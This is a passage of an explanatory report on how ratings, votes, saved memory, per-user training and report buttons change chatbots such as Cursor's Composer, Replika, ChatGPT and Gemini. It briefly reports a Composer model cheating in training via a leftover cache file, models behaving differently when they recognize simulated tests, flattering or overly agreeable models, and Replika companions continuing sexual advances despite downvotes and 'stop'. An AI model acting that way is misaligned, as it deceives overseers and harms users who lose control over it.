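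That condition is hard to meet. The flattering GPT-4o update had also done well with real users. Users' displeasure alone didn't correct Composer's faults, and engineers had to change how the reward worked. Engineers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a model in training that had to rebuild a deleted function and found part of the answer in a leftover cache file, which Cursor discovered with monitoring software. The clearer advantage of a five-hour cycle is that a correction can reach users on the same day, although a new fault can too.

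### One developer's share of the update

If a developer dislikes comments in code and deletes the ones Composer writes, his deletions could influence a checkpoint released that afternoon rather than months later. But everyone else who uses Composer gets the same checkpoint.

Suppose he supplies one in 50,000 of the interactions in each batch. Cursor could release about 33 checkpoints in a week, but his deletions would still make up only 1/50,000 of the evidence for each one. Training more often makes his reaction count sooner without giving it more weight. If most developers leave the comments in, the next checkpoint will keep writing them, and he will have to delete them again the same day.

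The woman with the tablecloth gave no clue to her taste in her question, but Composer can see some evidence of his, because its context includes recent files and his earlier messages. If his files contain no comments, a shared model could learn from many developers' reactions to leave comments out of code like his. It would then suit him better without storing anything about him, though a colleague who opened the same files would also get code without comments.

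### The plan to tailor Composer to organizations

In the March 2026 post, Jackson and colleagues wrote that they were exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations or types of work. Real-time training suits this because Cursor could train a separate version on the reactions of one company's developers.

Cursor doesn't appear to have released a model trained for one customer. ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a record of the product's plans as of September 9, 2026, lists internal rules, skills and plugins for teams, and access controls for large companies, but no such model. Lalkaka's *Introducing the Agent SDK* announced a toolkit on October 20 that lets teams define agents suited to how they work. These features seem to adapt the instructions and tools around a model, not its weights.

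Cursor's priorities have also changed. On August 14, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it. A month earlier, SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026). By November, the models menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok but no longer Composer. Composer 2.5 was still in service on November 5, when outages.live recorded a fault affecting it (*Cursor*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Grok models go through the five-hour loop.

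A model for one organization would also have much less data. A company with 500 developers who each make 40 requests a day would generate 20,000 requests daily. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dissatisfied follow-ups from 10% to 9.7%, Cursor would need about 140,000 requests for each version. Testing one such improvement would therefore take two weeks, though a larger one could be detected sooner. The developer who dislikes comments would have far more influence on this model than on the shared one, but he would still be one of 500.

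### Why code suits fast updates

When Composer edits a file, Cursor can check later whether the edit is still there, but OpenAI finds out whether the wax came out of the tablecloth only if the user chooses to say so.

Software can also check code without relying on anyone's opinion. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, a company that helped train Composer 2, gives the example of checking whether code compiles, meaning whether it can be turned into a working program. Flattery can't change the result of that test, but no such test exists for advice about a divorce or a business plan.

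Feedback on code is also fast, and much more plentiful than chatbot ratings. Developers have to keep, change or remove each edit to continue working, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour.

Chatbots could still benefit from live training. Jackson and colleagues wanted real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, adds in the podcast that models can sometimes recognize a simulated environment and behave differently in it. Both problems apply at least as much to a chatbot, whose task is almost entirely dealing with a person. But a chatbot company that copied the five-hour loop would have to rely mainly on people's reactions, with few independent checks on whether its answers were good.

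Even for code, an edit that stays in place isn't necessarily correct. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and a developer may delete good code because the plan changed.

Longer tasks will make feedback rarer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a developer looks at the result. The developer will then judge a finished piece of work, so the feedback will be more informative overall but won't identify the step that went wrong.

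Cursor addressed a similar problem in training Composer 2.5 by adding written hints. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's probabilities change. It then adjusts the weights so that the model comes closer to those probabilities without the reminder. The hint identifies what to change, as a typed complaint can. But Cursor creates the hints to teach behavior it wants from Composer in general, so they don't reflect any one developer's preferences.

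## Replika: votes that are said to teach your own companion

Luka, a US company, tells users of its app Replika that rating a message teaches their own chatbot. The app, launched in 2017, gives each user an AI companion that has a customizable avatar and can act as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. The app has more than 42 million users, according to its website.

Luka calls reacting to messages "the easiest way to teach your Replika" in a help page on feedback. Users can upvote or downvote a message, or mark it as Love, Funny, Meaningless or Offensive. Luka adds that it "might take a little while to notice the difference". Luka repeats the claim that feedback teaches the user's own Replika in its advice on updates: "By voting and reacting to messages, your AI learns and adapts!"

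The app also occasionally asks how a conversation makes the user feel. Replika says this feedback improves future conversations "not just for you, but for the Replika community as a whole".

Votes could both train a shared model and teach one person's companion, but the second use requires the software to keep a record of that person's votes and use it when the companion replies. Luka has published a fair amount about training on votes but almost nothing about such a record.

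### What Luka does with the votes

In a blog post from about 2023, Replika's developers wrote that they used votes to further train, or fine-tune, their language model. They also used the reactions to compare versions of the model. In A/B tests, poor versions tended to get more Meaningless flags and good ones fewer Offensive flags. The developers had also noticed that users upvote replies that agree with them, so the model may learn to agree too much. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a similar fault in 2025.

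Luka gave more detail in a letter of May 8, 2023, to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision against the company, summarizes the letter. Luka described two uses of its data. For "Chatbot Interaction", the software used a person's messages and details such as their profile and chosen interests to write replies to that person. For "Model Development", Luka used reactions, answers to the mood question, and short snippets of the surrounding conversation. It removed names and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

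The votes appear only under Model Development. Luka told the regulator that nobody could link this data to specific individuals. If that is right, the software can't use it to make one user's companion flirt less, just as Anthropic can't use ratings that are no longer linked to accounts to change one account's answers.

The letter doesn't rule out that votes affected the user's own companion. Luka said the Chatbot Interaction data "may include" the items it listed, so there could have been others. It also made the de-identified data from a database of users' chats, so it could have used the original votes for personalization. And Luka was writing to a privacy regulator, so it had a reason to stress de-identification, just as it has a reason to make voting sound worthwhile in its help pages. But the letter is better evidence than the help pages because it describes how the system worked, while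 in the help pages Luka only promises a result.

Luka's statements about training aren't entirely consistent either. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and then its chief executive, said in *Replika is building your next friend*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI apparently from late 2024, that the company did not train on users' conversations, but the letter had said that it trained on snippets of them. Luka may have changed its practice in between, or Kuyda may not have counted de-identified snippets as conversations. She also said that users' feedback led to constant updates and that the company was always testing several models. A companion could therefore change soon after a vote because Luka had moved its user to another model.

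### How a vote could teach one companion

Luka could make votes personal without training a separate model for each user. The software could write several candidate replies, score them, and adjust the scores with a record of the user's votes:

score for this user = shared score + personal adjustment.

Suppose the shared scorer gives a flirtatious reply 0.70 and a friendly one 0.60. If each downvote on flirting lowers this user's score for flirtatious replies by 0.04, three downvotes lower it to 0.58, and the software sends the friendly reply instead. The effect would appear within a few messages and carry over to new conversations, without changing other users' companions.

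The 2023 blog post describes parts of Replika's system, but not how votes would adjust a user's own companion. Luka's software sorted messages into five categories: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. It used these categories to filter out harmful candidate replies during training and to choose a suitable kind of reply in live conversations, where it also considered factors such as the user's relationship with the companion. Although that relationship is specific to one user, the post describes the votes as training a model for everyone.

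Luka also planned to let users regenerate replies and to collect rankings of the best ones. It said this was partly for users who wanted to make their companions more distinctive, but the only use it described for the rankings was further training.

Luka hasn't disclosed whether it stores votes in a companion's memory, whether it ranks replies differently for each user, or how long "a little while" is. It also doesn't say which software wrote a given message. Replika now combines Luka's own language models with models from other companies and scripted dialogue. If a downvoted line was scripted, a person wrote it, so there is no model behind it to improve. Luka can fine-tune another company's model only if that company allows it, though Luka could still use the votes to choose between models or rewrite their instructions.

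Users may see their companions improve even if votes have no personal effect. Luka advises users to keep chatting and reacting, and the chatting alone can change the next reply. If somebody downvotes a flirtatious message and then types "let's talk about my job", the companion will probably talk about the job. The typed message is enough to explain the change, but the user may well credit the vote.

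### Reviews from users who could not stop the advances

Some users reported that voting had not worked. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied Google Play reviews complaining of unwanted sexual behavior by Replika. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US version of the store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and long reviews, they used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and human annotators confirmed 800.

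In 85 of the 800 reviews (10.6%), users described failed safeguards, including votes, commands such as "stop", and the setting that defines the companion as a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. One reviewer complained that the companion kept trying to start a relationship however often they downvoted it. Another had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent advances and got them anyway. The researchers don't say how many of the 85 complaints concerned votes.

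Complaints that companions ignored "stop" are harder to explain than those about votes. A typed command enters the context, so it should affect the next reply, and pooled feedback can't fully explain why a companion ignores it. The model may have been poor at following instructions, or its training may have pushed it strongly toward romance.

Luka's business model may also have contributed. In 93 of the 800 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages followed by an offer of a paid subscription, and 106 reviews mentioned unwanted photos or requests for photos. Some people received a blurred image and had to pay to see it. If Luka's engineers built such offers into the app without connecting them to the votes, downvoting one would not have stopped the next.

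The reviews can't show how often votes failed. Suppose 40 of the 85 reviewers had tried downvoting. The failure rate would be at least 10% if 400 users in all had tried to stop flirtation this way, but it could be as low as 0.01% if 400,000 had. Outsiders don't know how many tried, and most people whose votes failed probably never wrote a review. Those whose companions stopped flirting had no reason to complain about harassment, so they are missing from the 800.

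Namvarpour and colleagues also had no chat logs, so they couldn't check whether a reviewer had downvoted the messages, or whether the advances had become less frequent without stopping. Their human annotators checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged, so the count excludes any complaints it missed. The reviews are evidence that some users tried several controls and still felt harassed, but a weak or faulty mechanism for learning from a user's own votes could produce the same complaints as having no such mechanism.

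### Why complaints fell in 2023

Namvarpour and colleagues also found that the monthly share of reviews complaining of sexual harassment peaked at 2.97%. They date the peak to December 2023 in their text, but their data end two months before that. Their timeline puts it in December 2022, which must be the right date.

The timeline lists several changes that may have contributed to the rise. By August 2021, Replika was using Luka's in-house version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on user feedback. In September 2022, companions became able to send selfies, but at first only female avatars could send erotic ones. Male avatars could do so from December, the month of the peak.

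Votes may have made the problem worse, if users who enjoyed flirting voted more often than those who didn't and so dominated the pooled data. Nobody has published a test of this, and the timing suggests that the selfies are a more likely cause.

On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing risks to minors and vulnerable people. Luka blocked the app there and restricted sexual features such as erotic role-play elsewhere. Harassment complaints in US store reviews then fell significantly. The restriction can explain this drop, unlike the block in Italy, because it applied in the US and limited what companions could do regardless of what their users had taught them.

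The fall may look larger than it was. Many users were angry about the restriction, and their reviews would have lowered the share of harassment complaints even if the number had stayed the same. For example, 30 harassment complaints are 3% of 1,000 reviews, but only 1.5% if another 1,000 people post reviews protesting the restriction. A real decline is still likely, because Luka had restricted the behavior that people were complaining about.

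By March 31, Luka had told the Garante that only people who were active users on February 1 could have sexual conversations with their companions. Votes could affect a companion's behavior only within that limit. Someone who joined on February 2 could not gain access by upvoting every romantic message, and a longtime user who had downvoted those messages for two years still had it.

In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend its order on several conditions, including that Luka plan a way for users to flag inappropriate content so that the chatbot would not produce it again. Luka replied in July that it had added such features. When the regulator later tested the app, it found that users could flag messages, but it could not determine what effect this had. Flags may still have had an effect, because Luka may have used them in training, which a tester could not see. But if a flag had reliably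 stopped similar messages in the same account, the testers should have been able to notice.

The April 2025 decision concerned Luka's legal grounds for using data, its privacy policy and its age checks, not whether votes worked. The Garante's later press release, *AI* (2025), reports a €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model. The regulator asked which kinds of personal data Luka uses and whether it anonymizes them. Luka's answers could settle whether a vote stays linked to the user who gave it.

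### When an update changes the companion

A change to the shared model can also undo what users believe they have taught their companion. In its advice on Replika updates, Luka says an update may include new conversation data, which can make a companion seem different. Luka tells users to keep chatting and reacting so that the companion "learns from you again", and expects the companion to feel like itself after a few conversations.

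A user might spend a year downvoting jokes. If Luka used her votes only to train the old model, a new model from another company would lack that training, and her companion might start joking again. If the software had stored a note that she dislikes jokes, the note could survive the update, but the new model might follow it less closely. In both cases, she might have to correct a companion that had seemed to know her taste.

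The promised recovery after a few conversations is too quick to come from ordinary training on pooled votes. Even with updates as fast as Cursor's, one user's reactions have almost no influence. A companion that recovers within days is more likely using recent messages and stored information about the user. That information could include the votes, but the companion could recover the same way without them.

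Kuyda acknowledged in the podcast that some of the 2023 safety updates had been "a little bit too robust". She said that when Luka substantially upgrades the model overnight, users feel they have lost their partner, and she spoke by phone with hundreds of them. Luka introduced a version history so that people could return to the model they had when they signed up. This may be the most effective way to recover a familiar personality, but it restores an earlier shared model and doesn't depend on anything the user's votes had taught.

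In 2026, Luka launched Replika 2.0, which it describes as the first full rebuild of the platform, with a new memory system. In its App Store listing, Luka promises a companion that remembers the user's "people, plans, and goals" and checks in without being asked. The listing doesn't mention votes or the version history. The help pages on voting are undated, so it is unclear whether they describe the rebuilt product. The new memory could store a preference inferred from a downvote, but Luka hasn't said that it does.

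## Changing a chatbot for one person: saved memory and per-user training

A user who wants short answers can write "keep answers under 100 words" in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a text box in the settings, and most of the answers she gets afterward will probably be short. OpenAI describes custom instructions as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. The software adds this text to the context, so the shared model receives it along with her question.

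The instruction works because companies train their models heavily to follow written requests. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on instructions a program can check, such as word limits. The model followed every instruction in 83.9% of the prompts.

A thumbs down doesn't give the model a request to follow, and even a record of the click wouldn't specify what to change. A saved instruction such as "Under 100 words" specifies the change and also applies to questions the user hasn't asked yet. But a hundred words are enough for a question about candle wax and too few for comparing two divorce settlements, so the user may sometimes have to ask for a longer answer.

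### How settings and memory enter the context

ChatGPT's personality settings serve the same purpose for people who don't want to write instructions. OpenAI doesn't explain how they work, but each choice probably adds an instruction the company wrote. Claude users can also write preferences or pick a style.

Memory gathers such text from conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's version developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a chat, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes notes without a request from the user. The version released in June 2026 also updates the notes as time passes, so a trip to Singapore first recorded as planned is later recorded as past. Users can read and correct a summary of the notes.

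If the woman with the tablecloth complains about long answers in several chats, dreaming could automatically produce the note "prefers short answers". But ChatGPT searches her history only when this seems likely to help, so a preference she mentioned in passing is less dependable than one in her custom instructions.

Claude's notes also come from chats, but Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature, launched in January 2026, can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search if the user connects them. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but that one person's emails and photos often exceed this many times over. Google's software therefore searches for relevant pieces and puts only those into the context, a technique Google calls "context packing".

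In November 2026, Google began letting Gemini users see, edit and delete what the chatbot remembers about them. The feature is officially for adult subscribers in the US, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that it also worked on a free account outside the US.

### Clicks that come close to updating memory

None of the three companies says that rating an ordinary answer updates the user's memory. OpenAI announced no such feature in its ChatGPT release notes from September 21 to October 30, 2026, or in the November 10 to 16 entries of *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the Malay edition of its general release notes. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes Claude's thumbs only as a way to submit feedback to Anthropic.

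Google most clearly separates feedback for the company from corrections for one user. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) asks users to click thumbs down when an answer is inaccurate or connects unrelated topics, and presents this as a way to help Google improve. When Gemini gets a user's tastes wrong, Woodward advises typing a correction such as "I don't like golf". Google's privacy terms would also let it use saved ratings for personalization, but Woodward doesn't mention that.

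Gemini users can also regenerate an answer without personalization. Unlike ordinary regeneration, this removes personal information from the context, which changes the probabilities of the possible answers.

ChatGPT has two buttons that affect memory more directly. ChatGPT may list the past chats, notes or files it used below an answer, and the user can sometimes mark one as relevant or not relevant. OpenAI doesn't specify what the mark does, but it presumably makes ChatGPT more or less likely to use that source again. The other button, "Don't mention this again", reduces later references to something in the memory summary without deleting the original source. Both buttons apply to remembered facts, so neither would shorten an answer about candle wax.

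OpenAI's retired daily briefing, Pulse, was an exception. Christina Kaplan, who led personalization for ChatGPT, said that a user's feedback would improve only that user's own Pulse the next day (Field, 2025, *OpenAI really, really wants you to start your day with ChatGPT Pulse*). Thumbs suited Pulse because each card had a topic, so a thumbs down on a card about tomatoes meant roughly "less gardening". A thumbs down on a chatbot's answer has no such obvious meaning. OpenAI now recommends scheduled tasks instead, which users set up by describing what they want.

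### Forgotten, misapplied and outdated notes

Stored preferences often fail to change an answer. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT followed users' preferences 55.3% of the time in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. One test checks whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. OpenAI's test questions may be harder than everyday ones.

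Sometimes the software never stores the preference, and sometimes it stores a note but doesn't find it later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls the second problem "functional forgetting", where the note still exists but other notes rank above it in the search. Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among Gemini's known faults. A user might say "I don't usually eat steak" and get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. This happens more often when the wording is ambiguous, which is another reason to write "under 100 words" instead of "a bit shorter".

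Gemini can also apply a correct note to a request where it has little relevance. Someone who likes coffee shops may ask it to plan a trip to Australia and get an itinerary full of them. It may also mistake another person's preference for the user's, for example when it finds a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought for a brother. In Woodward's example, Gemini sees hundreds of photos from a golf course and infers that a parent loves golf, when the parent only went to be with a son. Inferring taste from behavior is risky even when the system is learning about just one person and has far more evidence than a few clicks.

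Notes can also go out of date. Google warns that Gemini may miss a user's divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner. Dreaming should reduce such errors in ChatGPT, but it can only pick up changes that appear in the chats or other sources it reads.

Removing an incorrect memory can take several steps. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the same information may also be in a file or a connected app. OpenAI says the memory summary and the list of sources below an answer may both be incomplete. A user who gets an odd answer may therefore be unable to find the information behind it.

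### Training on one person's follow-up messages

Software could train a model on one person's messages instead of storing notes. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own reaction to a complaint. The method uses the conversation so far (*x*), the model's answer (*y*) and the user's next message (*o*).

The software shows the model the conversation again, this time with the user's next message attached as a hint. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It goes through the old answer token by token and compares how likely the model finds each token with and without the hint. For token *y*ᵢ, the training signal is

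*A*ᵢ = log [ *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens) ].

A positive signal makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, but gives it 0.03 with the objection in its context. The signal is log(0.03 / 0.60) ≈ −3.0, so training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is about 0.05. Training on the objection thus corrects the part of the answer that caused it, whereas a thumbs down applies to the whole answer.

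This method needs no reward model and no software to sort messages into praise and complaints. That sorting produced many errors in the studies of public chat logs. Unrelated follow-up messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the signals for the email were close to zero.

The researchers used real people's messages only to improve shared models. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after the model trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations. In all the personalization tests, AI models played the users.

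In the first of these tests, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and also judged the summaries. It chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200.

The researchers also reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both user and judge in that test.

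These conditions were favorable because the simulated users replied to every answer and had consistent tastes, and the same model wrote their replies and judged the outcome. A win rate measures how often the judge preferred an answer, not by how much.

The trained model did as well as the untrained model given a full written description of the user's preferences, and sometimes better. So for a preference as simple as short answers, the woman with the tablecloth could get most of the benefit from one sentence in her settings, without waiting for 50 interactions. Per-user training is more useful for people who can't describe what they like.

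### How long it takes one person to give enough feedback

Suppose a chatbot needed 50 ratings to learn a user's taste. If the user rated one message in 1,000, about as often as Meta AI's users give hearts, this would take 50,000 messages, or almost seven years at 20 messages a day. Two hundred ratings would take 27 years. Both estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the model learns as much from a click as from a simulated user's written reply.

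Users give feedback much more often in written follow-ups. Peng and colleagues found feedback in 18% of follow-up messages in WildChat. At that rate, a user who sends 20 messages a day, half of them follow-ups, would give feedback almost twice a day.

| Type of feedback | Share of all messages | Messages needed for 50 | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, at the rate of Meta AI's hearts | 0.1% | 50,000 | Almost 7 years |
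| Rating, at the rate of Cider Chat's users | 0.6% | 8,300 | 14 months |
| Written feedback of any kind | 9% | 560 | 4 weeks |
| Written feedback on style or missing detail | 1.2% | 4,300 | 7 months |

The last row is lower because most complaints concern errors or missed instructions, which reveal little about taste. It is only a rough estimate because it uses the 13% share of such complaints in Shi and colleagues' small sample.

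These figures are also averages. Someone who rated every answer would reach 50 ratings in three days. A system that only had to choose between long and short answers could work with fewer.

### Filling in the missing ratings

*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) tries to overcome the shortage by having the model predict the ratings that users don't give. Each user gets a personal embedding, about 20,000 numbers that the software places before the user's text as if they were ten extra words. The model can use these numbers as a description of the user, though people can't read them.

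A user's feedback consists of a written comment and a score. The software adjusts that user's embedding so that the model would have predicted the comment better. It also trains the model to guess the score. On a ten-point scale, guessing 7 when the user gave 8 gets a reward of 0.9, while an exact guess gets 2. The software then trains the shared weights toward answers with high scores, using the model's guess when a user gives no score. Incomplete answers get no reward, so the model can't make up for a missing fact with a pleasing tone.

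Cao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with 256 simulated users, each with tastes in 17 areas such as travel and music. Each user had 51 training interactions, followed by new tasks for evaluation. The researchers varied how often users gave feedback. The scores below are out of 10.

| Method | Feedback 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
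| Written profile in the context | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Written profile, plus training of the shared model | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE, plus relevant past conversations in the context | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

COPE lost only 0.16 points when feedback fell from 75% to 25%. But 25% is still 250 times the rate at which Meta AI's users give hearts. At that rate, 0.1%, the 256 users would have given about 13 pieces of feedback in total, and 95% of them would have given none. The model would have had very little evidence to learn to predict scores from, and almost none about any particular user.

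Most of the improvement also came from training the shared model. With feedback 25% of the time, that training raised the written profile's score by 0.88 points, and personal embeddings added another 0.13. COPE therefore partly adapts the model for everyone, and a user could benefit mainly from other people's feedback. A human annotator who compared 204 pairs of answers without seeing the scores also preferred COPE to the trained model with a written profile, but this was only one person.

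### Written guesses about the user

Self-distillation and COPE both store preferences in a form that the user can't read. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) object in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* that self-distillation from raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. Their alternative, HypReflect, first writes guesses about the user, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. One guess might be "prefers short answers to household questions".

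HypReflect makes separate guesses from successive parts of the history. It then compares them, merges those that agree and revises those that later evidence contradicts. Finally, it uses self-distillation to train the model with these guesses in its context.

Hwang and colleagues compared HypReflect with plain self-distillation on three tests with three small models. HypReflect scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons, and a version that also kept summaries of past chats scored higher in all nine, by 0.4 to 6.5 percentage points. A simpler method that kept revising a single summary scored worse than plain self-distillation in six of the nine. Its errors accumulated, and recent messages displaced older preferences that were still valid. ChatGPT's memory also keeps updating a summary and may have the same weakness, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparable test.

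In one of the three tests, simulated travelers gave no written feedback and revealed their tastes only by choosing flights, up to 25 times each. The model had to predict each traveler's last choice. The largest of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 41.7% of the time without training, 46.8% with written guesses alone, and 76.0% with both guesses and training.

Software can therefore learn a lot from clicks that choose between known options, like the clicks in ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons. But the researchers seem to have trained one model on all the travelers. If so, the model learned to interpret anyone's choices, and no traveler needed separate weights.

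### Obstacles to a model for each user

Storage need not be a serious obstacle. At two bytes per number, a COPE embedding takes about 40 kilobytes. Embeddings for 500 million people would take 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, although a bigger model would need bigger embeddings. Giving each person a separate copy of a model with 4 billion parameters would take 8 gigabytes per person, or 4 million terabytes in total.

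The extra computing is harder to avoid. With a shared model, a server can process many people's requests together using one set of weights. If everyone had different weights, the server would have to load each person's first, and training them would take more computing. Even written notes require a lot of computing at this scale. OpenAI could offer its 2026 memory system to free users only after cutting the required computing by a factor of about five. Cao and colleagues suggest training for one group of users at a time, while everyone else relies on past conversations in the context.

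Personal weights also depend on the shared model they were trained with. If the company replaced that model, it would have to retrain the personal weights from stored conversations or start over, whereas a written note can carry over to the new model.

Per-user training also raises privacy problems. The company would have to keep feedback linked to an account, whereas Anthropic, for example, now removes the user's ID before using feedback. Requests to forget something would be harder to honor too. A user can delete one line from a list of notes, but training spreads a conversation's influence over many weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that this makes a particular piece of information much harder to trace or delete. The company could restore an older copy of the weights, but the user would lose everything the model had learned since.

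A personal model could also learn to flatter its user. If a user thanks the chatbot whenever it praises her business plan, self-distillation will probably make praise more likely, and no other users' reactions will counteract this. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless preferences from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. They suggest adding principles to the hint the model receives during training, but haven't tested whether this works.

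With per-user training, safety testing would have to cover far more models. If a million users each had a model that changed daily, there would be seven million new versions a week, compared with about 33 at Cursor's pace. Automated tests could check some of them, but staff couldn't talk at length to each one. Written notes are easier to control because the company can test the shared model with many different notes and filter out dangerous ones.

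A company could avoid most of these problems by having the chatbot respond to a thumbs down by asking what was wrong and offering to save a note, such as "prefers short answers". The woman with the tablecloth would need one more click, and the company wouldn't have to train anything. The chatbot would have to ask her why she clicked rather than guess, because a wrong note would affect all her later chats.

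## What a report button does

A report opens a case at the company about a message, a character or an account, and the case ends with a decision on whether something broke the rules or the law. A nine-paragraph answer about candle wax breaks no rule, so reporting it would achieve nothing. A report would suit a case where someone on a companion app is talking to Coach Mia, a character another user created, and Coach Mia urges her not to eat for three days. She reports the message because she wants this to stop.

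Ratings and reports can start with the same button. OpenAI tells users to report a ChatGPT message by tapping thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Someone who stops after the first tap has not reported the message. Luka, the developer of Replika, described using the app's "Offensive" reaction, which sounds like a report, to compare versions of its model.

### Google Play's rule

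Many Android apps have a report button because Google requires one. Google announced the rule in October 2023, to apply from early 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive content* (2023). The rule covers apps that generate content with AI, including chatbot apps in which conversation is a central feature.

Under Google's current policy, *AI-Generated Content*, apps "must contain in-app user reporting or flagging features" that let people report offensive content to the developer without leaving the app. The wording on how developers use those reports is weaker: "Developers should utilize user reports to inform content filtering and moderation in their apps."

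Google can check whether an app has the required report button by opening the app. It would have a much harder time checking whether the developer uses the reports, which the policy says developers should do. The policy sets no deadline for reviewing reports and doesn't require a reply or any change to the model. In guidance on the Android Developers Blog (2024), Google called monitoring and prioritizing user feedback especially important for generative AI apps, and warned that it could reject or remove apps that broke its rules.

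A small developer can satisfy the rule by doing very little. The webcomic app Tappytoon lets readers report messages from its chat characters, but in *How can I report a message in the Character Chat?* it promises only to take the feedback "into account".

### A report in ChatGPT

OpenAI also accepts reports about shared links, forum posts, advertisements and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and can publish. People using a custom GPT can report either the conversation or the whole GPT.

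Software and human reviewers look for violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026) lists actions the company can take in response: warn or ban an account, stop someone from sharing content, block a search result, restrict a custom GPT or remove a forum post.

Most of these measures suit content that a person has published. In a private chat, the reporter wrote the prompts and the model wrote the answers, so there is nobody else to warn or ban. She probably wants the model not to give that answer again, but this isn't on the list. The closest measure would be a global adaptation. On its help page about reporting, OpenAI says its Model Quality team may apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources in future.

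OpenAI aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and promises to tell the people who file them, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action, so the company decides who gets a reply.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting process in September 2025. Its researchers set up an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, sometimes adding that the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's web form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* records one reply in two weeks, which arrived after seven days and didn't identify the report it answered.

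The test shows how little a user may hear back after reporting an answer, but not what OpenAI did with the reports. Reviewers may have read all 20, or treated them as one case because they came from one account and two conversations. CCDH doesn't describe repeating the prompts afterward, which would have given some evidence of whether the answers had changed.

### A report on Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to user-made characters, so it has more content to remove. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers July to September 2025. Character.AI told eSafety that when users reported child sexual abuse material, self-harm content or pornographic images, it removed the content and banned the account responsible.

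Over three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports worldwide about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. It had 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, so there were about 333 confirmed reports per moderator, or fewer than four a day. The real workload was larger because moderators also have to read the reports they reject. eSafety published only confirmed reports, so readers can't calculate what share of all reports led to action. Its findings also don't cover whether Character.AI told the people who filed reports what it had decided.

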